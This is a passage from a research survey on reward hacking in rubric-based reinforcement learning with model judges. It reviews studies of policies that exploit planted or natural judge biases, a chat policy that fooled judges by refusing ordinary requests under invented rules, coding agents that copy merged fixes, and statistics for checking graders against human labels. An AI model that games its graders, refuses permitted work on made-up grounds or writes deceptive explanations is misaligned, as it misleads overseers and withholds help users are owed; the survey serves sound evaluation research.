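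Jackson and colleagues don't report how often either behaviour occurred. The rewards came from users rather than a model judge, and both loopholes were stable until Cursor closed them. The case is therefore evidence that a coding policy can learn to avoid being graded, but not that it can exploit random verdicts or a change of grader.

### Planting a bias and waiting

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit a judge, because nobody knows all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the bias themselves. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and another only checks for a chosen feature. The policy receives

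reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judging roles. The planted biases favoured particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or the policy's praise of its own answer. Each of the eight runs combined one bias with one type of task.

Six of the eight policies learned to exploit the bias. The team counted exploitation as starting at the first step where two measures crossed set thresholds: the gap between the policy's reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. The final columns of the table compare each policy's score on a benchmark for its type of task with the score of a policy trained without the planted bias.

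| Planted bias | Task | Onset | Odds ratio | Score with bias | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medicine | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Medicine | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Particular format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
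| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers. Policies generally took longer to exploit features with low ratios, probably because ordinary training was discouraging those features at the same time. This pattern is based on only six runs.

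Two policies did not exploit their bias. One was offered a bonus for blessing phrases in instruction following, and the other for the particular format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policies to discover in the time available.

Given these delays, a judge version that had one of these biases for only the first 50 steps would have been replaced before any of the six onsets. But a feature that the policy already produces often could earn extra reward from the first step. Onset times from small chat runs also don't carry over to coding runs with far larger batches. CHERRL kept each bias in place throughout training, so it did not show what happens to the habit once the bonus disappears.

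The same team built an agent that looks for the onset in training logs without being told which bias was planted. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from one run. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation each missed half of the cases. Comparing early and late rollouts therefore seems to matter, because a habit that looks harmless in one answer becomes suspicious when it spreads to most answers.

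### A weak judge compared with three stronger ones

Natural biases are harder to measure than planted ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for them using a panel of three strong judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

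Every 25 training steps, each judge graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per field. The team then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel judges / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
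| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if exploitation doesn't, because it also counts random false passes, which make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements become rarer. If the judge grants 60 deserved and 40 false new credits at an early check, then 20 deserved and 40 false at a later one, the rate climbs from 40% to 67% with no increase in false credits.

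Other results make real exploitation likely. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, which a constant rate of random errors would not cause. On HealthBench, the policy trained under the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained under the strong judge improved until the end and reached 31.6%.

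GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it assumed something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. In a coding task, the first type of error might be crediting a patch that contains only a fix when the criterion requires both a fix and a regression test.

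These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy seems to have increasingly exploited stable weaknesses rather than moving from one temporary weakness to another. Replacing one judge with another that has the same weaknesses might therefore slow the exploitation without ending it.

A more accurate judge also can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. In medicine, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the policy trained under the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A coding rubric that mostly rewards additions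 could similarly favour sprawling patches.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software then calculates how probable those answers would be without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Unlike the gap, the training reward under the weak judge did not indicate when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of the run.

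The team trained only one policy for each combination of field and judge, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would differ. The panel can also be wrong, though its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

A stronger judge can detect exploitation only if the policy cannot fool that judge too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it could. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The team then used the small judges to train three chat policies for up to 1,200 steps.

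Every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually got close to the maximum score from that judge, while its score from gpt-oss-120b declined. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also approached the maximum score, but gpt-oss-120b rated them highly too. Its ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the team read the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to deceive both the small judge and the large one by refusing ordinary requests, citing invented rules against them and then declaring the refusals correct.

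The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark against a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the judge's instructions were rewritten to forbid it. Policies based on Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

A team that replaces its judge therefore can't assume that an exploit will stop working. Agreement on saved answers also doesn't show how well a judge will work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Scores from gpt-oss-120b fell in training with the non-reasoning judge and were deceptively high after training with the reasoning judge. These results are all from general chat,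 where no tests could expose a useless answer.

### Did the try-on judge change?

One study does claim that a rubric reward changed during training. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment. In one of their runs, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of person and garment, then judged every image against it. The share of criteria that it marked as failed fell and then rose:

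| Training steps | 1–5 | 6–19 | Around 40 | Around 60 | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria failed | 11% | 14% | 3% | 15% | 19% |

The team concludes that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality, and calls the reward non-stationary. In this report's terms, that would mean the grader had changed. But a fixed judge would produce the same pattern if the images improved until step 40 and then got worse.

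The study contains evidence that the images did get worse. In a separate evaluation, GPT-5 counted errors in images of test garments, weighting serious ones more heavily. The error score rose from 5.06 at step 40 to between 5.5 and 5.6 at step 60. The model had also begun to blur garment textures, perhaps because smooth images passed more of the rubric's yes-or-no criteria. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute the low failure rate at step 40 to improvement in the model, so they already explain half of the pattern by a change in the policy.

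This explanation fits the results at step 60 less well. The model still scored higher than the untrained model when GPT-5 applied rubrics to the test garments, but the training judge marked more criteria as failed than it had at the start. A few difficult pairs of person and garment may have raised the failure rate, since each training step appears to have covered only three pairs, each with its own rubric. The provider may also have changed the hosted judge. The team warns that such a change could silently alter the reward, but reports no sign that it happened.

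A change in the policy alone therefore explains the figures at least as well as a change in the judge does. Regrading saved images from steps 40 and 60 on the same day, with their original rubrics, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the judge had stayed the same, it would again fail about 3% of criteria for the step 40 images and 15% for the step 60 images. If only the judge had changed, the two sets would have similar failure rates.

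### Style in judgments of code

Code judges also have stable biases that a policy might exploit. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on programs in five languages. Longer variable names and comments that vouched for the code generally made verdicts more favourable. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a program but accepted it after such a change.

Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports a similar preference for style over correctness in a rubric judge that read patches without running them. The result comes from a company article, not a research paper, and Faros sells software for evaluating coding models. On feature requests from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks in real repositories, the judge gave high scores to some patches that passed no tests. Patches that passed no tests averaged 0.86 for one model that solved only 16% of the tasks, and lower for another that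 solved 33%.

Faros then tried to raise the scores. Adding comments to failed patches had almost no effect, even when the comments claimed that the patch was correct. Adding logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches lowered their scores by 0.05 on average, mainly because the rubric penalized work outside the task. Faros infers that the judge was responding to the overall structure of the code, but did not test this directly.

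The two studies' results on comments differ, possibly because Faros's judge checked each patch against a detailed rubric for the task. Neither study trained a policy. Reinforcement learning would try far more variations than either team did, and could reinforce any that raised the score.

GRPO offers some protection because a bonus that every rollout in a group receives cancels out. The bias matters only when styles differ within a group, and training can then gradually favour the higher-scoring style. The score differences between styles may be large. Faros found that failed patches by GPT-4o scored 0.61 on average with one set of coding tools and 0.40 with another, though part of that gap may reflect how close the patches from each set came to working.

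### The missing experiment in coding

A brief search found no published case of a coding policy exploiting a judge swap, a rubric revision or random verdicts. The closest work concerns tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that look up the original pull request or the merged fix instead of solving the problem. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), a study of 20 runs on Python repositories, an agent changed the grader during training by repairing faulty tests. The repairs preserved the policy's coding ability, whereas penalties based on monitoring its output either encouraged deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions. The study used no model judge, and it changed the tests to remove loopholes, not to see whether the policy would exploit the changes.

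A direct test could borrow CHERRL's planted biases. The researchers would choose a harmless feature that a program can count and that the policy already produces occasionally, such as a comment calling an edit necessary. Starting from the same checkpoint, they would train policies under six conditions:

| Condition | Treatment of the feature | What exploitation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No effect on the score | None, so this gives the normal frequency |
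| Lasting bias | Bonus throughout the run | The feature spreads and remains common |
| Temporary weakness | Bonus for 100 steps only | The feature spreads during those steps and may persist |
| Random verdicts | Errors unrelated to the feature | No difference from the control expected |
| Variable scores, no pass mark | More variable scores with the same average | Little or no spread expected |
| Variable scores, with a pass mark | More variable scores with the same average | The feature spreads in patches that deserve to fail |

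The last two conditions should not divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so can reward variability even without a pass mark. In the temporary condition, the bonus should start only after the researchers have measured the feature's normal frequency. They could create the bonus by changing the judge in some runs and the rubric in others.

The researchers could measure the results by adapting the protocol in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses, and the researchers track the criteria that only the training judge credits. A policy can fool both judges, so the experiment would also need hidden tests and human reviewers who don't know which condition produced each patch. It would take 18 runs with three random seeds per condition, or 36 if the researchers tested both judge changes and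 rubric changes in every condition.

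## How do teams check a grader against held-out human labels?

Teams check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of people who judged the same rollouts independently. The labels are held out if nobody has used them to train the judge, tune its prompt or revise the rubric. Evaluation studies have compared code judges with people this way, and the best judge came close to human accuracy on clearly worded criteria. Neither Xiaomi nor Kuaishou has published such a comparison for the judge in its training run.

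### Old labels and fresh labels

Rescoring an anchor set reveals changes in the grader. But the set's rollouts come from before the run or early in it, so rescoring them can't show whether the policy has since learned a new way to exploit the grader. To find that out, reviewers have to periodically label a random sample of the current policy's rollouts.

A team that has kept its old grader can have both graders score both sets of rollouts. Suppose a team changed its judge between week 1 and week 5. The table gives the share of patches that passed in an invented example:

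| | Rollouts from week 1 | Rollouts from week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 60% | 72% |
| New grader | 57% | 62% |
| Human reviewers | 60% | 61% |

The training log would show a rise from 60% to 62%, because the old grader scored the first week and the new one scored the fifth. That small rise combines two larger changes:

change in the log = policy change under the old grader + grader change on the new rollouts

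+2 = (72 − 60) + (62 − 72) = 12 − 10

The policy improved by 12 points according to the old grader but by only 1 point according to the reviewers, so the old grader had probably begun to pass patches that it should have failed. Rescoring the week 1 rollouts with the old grader would not reveal this, since it still passes 60% of them. The new grader is 3 points stricter than the old one on the week 1 rollouts but 10 points stricter on the new rollouts, so comparing the graders only on the week 1 rollouts would also understate the effect of the switch.

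The comparison works only if the reviewers label before seeing the grader's verdict, since they may otherwise defer to it. The fresh sample also has to be random. A team looking for exploits may want to read the highest-scoring rollouts as well, but the error rate among those doesn't describe the whole run. If a team uses an anchor to correct the judge's prompt, that anchor is no longer held out and needs a replacement.

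### Why agreement alone misleads

Similar pass rates don't prove that the grader and the reviewers passed the same patches, so the team has to compare individual verdicts. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of verdicts that match the labels. It says little when most patches are good. Suppose reviewers accepted 170 of 200 anchors and rejected 30, and three judges then graded the same patches:

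| | Passes everything | Lenient judge | Balanced judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches passed, of 170 | 170 | 165 | 153 |
| Bad patches passed, of 30 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| False-pass rate | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| False-fail rate | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 74% | 90% |

A judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 85% of the time. The other two judges have the same agreement rate, but the lenient one passes half of the bad patches.

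Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers pass 85% of the patches and the lenient judge passes 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.85 × 0.90 of the patches and both fail 0.15 × 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.78. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

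Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on good patches and its accuracy on bad ones. It also gives the gap between the average rewards of good and bad rollouts, which sets the strength of the training signal:

gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The gap is 0.47 for the lenient judge and 0.80 for the balanced judge, but a team that looked only at agreement would consider them equally good.

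Kappa is less suitable for tracking a judge through a run because it depends on the share of patches that are good. The balanced judge, which wrongly accepts 10% of bad patches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, has a kappa of 0.67 when 85% of patches are good. If the policy improves until 95% are good, the same judge's kappa falls to 0.43, which a team could mistake for a decline in the judge's accuracy.

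The two error rates don't have this problem, but the false-pass rate is hard to estimate when bad patches are rare. With 30 bad patches, an observed rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. A team can add bad patches to its anchor set, as long as it reports the two rates separately instead of a single agreement figure.

### Detecting a small change

Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 180 of 200 anchors, or 90%. The usual standard error of that figure is

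√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

A team that wants few false alarms might react only when agreement falls by at least three standard errors, which is 6.4 points. It would then not react to a drop from 90% to 85%.

This alarm is less sensitive than it could be, because the standard error measures how much agreement would vary between random samples of patches, and here the patches are the same both times. The team can instead compare the verdicts anchor by anchor. Suppose 12 verdicts that used to match the labels are now wrong, and 2 that used to be wrong now match. The other 186 are as right or wrong as before, so they give no information about a change.

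An exact McNemar test starts by assuming that the grader is the same as before, so each of the 14 changes is equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. Under that assumption, the chance of 2 or fewer changes in a given direction is 106 / 16,384. Doubling it to allow for a shift in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.013, so a split this uneven would be unusual for an unchanged grader.

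An inconsistent judge makes the test weaker, because its random reversals add changes in both directions. The drop in agreement is 5 points in every row of this table:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

Taking the majority of several readings of each anchor removes some of those reversals, but the two checks are comparable only if they use the same number of readings. If a judge gives the right verdict on an anchor 80% of the time, the majority of five readings is right 94% of the time. Comparing an old majority with a single new reading would therefore make an unchanged judge seem less accurate.

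The test can also miss a grader that becomes more lenient. Suppose the balanced judge starts to pass 8 good patches and 8 bad patches that it used to fail. The eight corrections offset the eight new errors, so agreement stays at 90%, but the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 37%. A second test on the direction of the changes would catch this, since all 16 went from fail to pass.

Repeated checks create false alarms. If a team tests its grader 20 times during a run and reacts to any p-value below 0.05, an unchanged grader has up to about a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming the checks are independent. Testing ten criteria separately at each check would make that chance much higher. Dividing the threshold by the 20 checks gives 0.0025, which keeps the overall risk below 5%. However, the result of 12 changes for the worse against 2 for the better would no longer meet the threshold,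 and 13 of the 14 changes would have to be for the worse.

A reasonable compromise is to treat a p-value like 0.013 as a reason to rescore the anchors with the current grader and, if it is still available, the old one. Using both matters because the original readings may have been unusually lucky, which would make every later check against them look like a decline.

Fresh rollouts can't be paired across weeks because each week's patches are different. A team would need about 680 labels each week to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 85% at the 0.05 level. With 200, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 10 points or more. So fresh labels are better suited to finding new kinds of mistake than to measuring small changes in agreement.

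### Human labels for coding rollouts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of human labels for checking graders. The coding part of its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 843 items drawn from 210 repository tasks. Each item pairs a complete coding rollout, averaging 49,400 tokens, with one criterion that the rollout either meets or doesn't. Many criteria concern how the agent followed instructions and used its tools, so the benchmark tests more than the quality of the final patch.

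The researchers tested five professional annotation teams on a pilot set and hired the most accurate one for coding. An internal group relabelled everything without seeing the hired team's answers, and the researchers settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. Across the coding items and a larger set of research reports, the two groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.808.

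In the coding part, 698 items pass and 145 fail. A judge that always passed would therefore agree with 83% of the labels, which is why Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on coding | Implied gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% | 0.43 |
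| Average of the two human groups | 90.5% | 0.81 |

The best judge came within about a point of the human average. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because their labels went into the final answers and any mistake that both groups made counts as correct. The benchmark is also easier than a live run in one respect, because the researchers removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a rubric in training may still contain such criteria.

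The main results don't separate false passes from false fails. The researchers read the errors and found that GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding, treating optional steps as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, the three judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6%, so replacing one judge with another of similar accuracy could reverse many individual verdicts.

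A judge's accuracy also depended heavily on how many criteria it checked at once. The researchers gave six judges several criteria in one call on a fifth of the benchmark. With four or five coding criteria, every judge did worse than with one, often by 20 points or more. If a team validates its judge on single criteria but has it apply a whole rubric in one call during training, the published accuracy may be far too high. Teams therefore need to test the judge against the labels in exactly the way the training run uses it.

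Voting across repeated readings helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained up to 4.5 points on coding, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, so repeated readings reinforced the wrong answer.

### High agreement with a low kappa

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from real sessions with coding agents and graded the finished work 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 criteria. Two annotators with software experience independently graded 56 pieces of work. A third read their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set the final grades. This gave 616 final grades, one per criterion for each piece of work.

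In the study's headline result, the judge agreed with the final grades on whether work was usable (a grade above 0) 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the annotators. On the full three-point scale, the judge agreed with the final grades much less than the annotators did. Its average kappa, weighted by the importance of each criterion, was 0.17, while the annotators' was 0.54.

That second comparison favours the annotators, because the person who set the final grades had read theirs. Comparing the judge directly with each annotator is fairer:

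| Criterion | Kappa between the two annotators | Average kappa between judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Requirement implementation | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The judge still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Shi and colleagues take the usability result as support for partly replacing human assessment. The result supports using the judge to reject unusable work, but gives little reason to trust the judge to rank usable patches, as Xiaomi's judge does.

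The table also shows that the two annotators barely agreed beyond chance on robustness and readability. Tests rarely measure these qualities, which is a natural reason to add a judge to a coding reward. A low kappa doesn't always mean that the annotators disagreed often, because kappa can also be low when nearly all the work gets the same grade. The judge's robustness grades had a kappa of 0 but were always within one point of the final grade.

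The researchers tuned the judge's instructions over several rounds by comparing its grades with the final human grades. The published agreement between the judge and the human graders appears to have been measured on that same set of graded work. If so, the labels were not held out, and agreement on new work could be lower.

### Test results as a substitute for labels

Some teams check a rubric judge against test results because these are far cheaper than human labels. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI (2026) did this for 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. They adapted Raghavendra and colleagues' method, in which an agent writes a rubric for each task and a judge scores patches without running them.

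Within a task, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed about 83% of the time. Passing patches averaged 0.84 and failing ones 0.51. Some 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. These shares resemble false-pass and false-fail rates, but they depend on the score cutoffs the researchers chose, and the labels come from tests rather than people.

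The difference matters because the tests are sometimes wrong. In one Django task, a patch passed every designated test but removed a feature that users rely on when they sort results explicitly. The patch scored 0.08 on the rubric, partly because of this removal. Some of the other deductions were mistaken, but it would be misleading to count the case as a simple grader error.

In other cases the judge was clearly at fault. Four patches for another Django task made the same effective change to the default file permissions and changed nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, so some of the verdicts had to be wrong. Gerek and colleagues state that their measurements don't establish how often individual verdicts are wrong. They propose having humans review the criteria and verdicts, but have not done so.

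Their repeat tests also show that, for code, writing a new rubric can change scores more than rerunning the judge with the same one. When the judge scored 400 patches five times with the same rubric, 4.8% of its verdicts on individual criteria varied, and the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.02 within a task. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, the standard deviation was 0.08. A team that regenerates rubrics during a run therefore needs to rescore its anchors each time, even if the judge is highly repeatable.

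### When people disagree or change their minds

Errors in the labels limit how accurate a grader can seem. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader will match them only 95% of the time. A grader that is right 95% of the time will match them 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, if its errors are independent of the label errors.

Different groups of reviewers can also apply different standards. On RuVerBench's coding items, the hired annotators had a balanced accuracy of 94.8% against the final labels, and the internal group had 86.2%. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 83.0%. If one group labels the anchors and another labels the fresh rollouts, a team may mistake the difference between the groups for a change in the grader.

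A single reviewer's standard can change too. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which practitioners checked automated graders of language-model output. People need criteria before they can grade, but they learn which criteria they care about by grading. A reviewer might accept the first patch that adds an unrequested configuration option, then object to the practice after seeing it in thirty more. The reviewer's later labels would be stricter even if the policy, judge and written rubric had stayed the same.

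More recent projects try to settle the human standard before relying on it. Peng and colleagues reviewed the pilot errors with the annotators and clarified the guidelines before the final labelling. Shi and colleagues revised the human rubric and repeated the independent grading until they considered agreement high. They then finalized the human grades before tuning the judge, so they could not adjust the human standard to suit it. But the average kappa of 0.34 between their annotators suggests that much of the disagreement on fine distinctions remained.

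Having people revise the rubric seems to help the judge too. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Gerek et al., 2025), developers corrected a generated rubric for each bug before human raters and a model judge applied it. The judge agreed less with the raters when it used the uncorrected rubric.

All of these projects had a fixed collection of work to label. In a long run, the policy keeps producing new behaviour, so reviewers may keep finding new objections. A team can detect this by mixing old anchors into each fresh batch without identifying them to the reviewers, then applying the same paired test to the old and new labels. If the new labels differ consistently from the originals, the reviewers' standard has changed.

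The team must then either ask the reviewers to return to the original guidelines or adopt the stricter standard and relabel every anchor. Relabelling only the fresh rollouts would make the judge seem to have become more lenient. If the team stores the guideline version with each label, it can separate the two standards later.

### What happens inside training runs

Training reports contain much less of this evidence. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on science questions, not code. A frozen judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each answer using a rubric and a source passage that the policy couldn't see. On held-out questions, the share of available rubric points rose from 26.1% before training to 71.7% afterwards.

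The held-out questions test whether the policy has merely memorised its training tasks, but the same judge scored them, so they don't test whether its scores are right. That would require held-out human labels. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent measurements of the judge's agreement with people or other judges, and that the held-out scores can't rule out reward hacking specific to their judge.

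Bhattarai and colleagues relied instead on precautions such as a low temperature, a fixed output format and a score of zero for unreadable verdicts. These make the scores steadier or more conservative, but not necessarily accurate. A good answer still fails if the grader's verdict is unreadable. Tests with known answers give better evidence of improvement. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, though they report only one training run.

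The practices in this section therefore have very different standing:

| Practice | Where it has been used or proposed |
|---|---|
| Training the judge on human annotations | A coding run, by Kuaishou |
| Regrading checkpoints with a panel of stronger judges | Training runs in medicine and science, by Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Asking people to review accepted rubric updates | Training runs outside coding, by Wang and colleagues |
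| Measuring a code judge against human labels | Evaluation only, by Peng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues |
| Measuring a rubric judge against test results | Evaluation only, by Gerek and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Rescoring fixed anchors and labelling fresh rollouts throughout a coding run | A recommendation, which neither Xiaomi nor Kuaishou describes following |
| Paired tests, corrections for repeated checks and blind relabelling of anchors | Recommendations based on standard statistics |

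Cost alone probably doesn't explain why coding teams haven't published such checks. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours labelling 2,458 items, about 12 minutes each, and priced the work at $49 an hour. At that rate, labelling 200 anchors would cost about $2,000, compared with $2.6 million for reinforcement learning in Xiaomi's larger run. Long patches might take several times longer to label, and a team would need to find reviewers who know the code.

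Fresh labels for 50 random rollouts could cost even less, about $500. If the policy used a new trick in 5% of its rollouts, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one example, although the reviewers would still have to recognise it.
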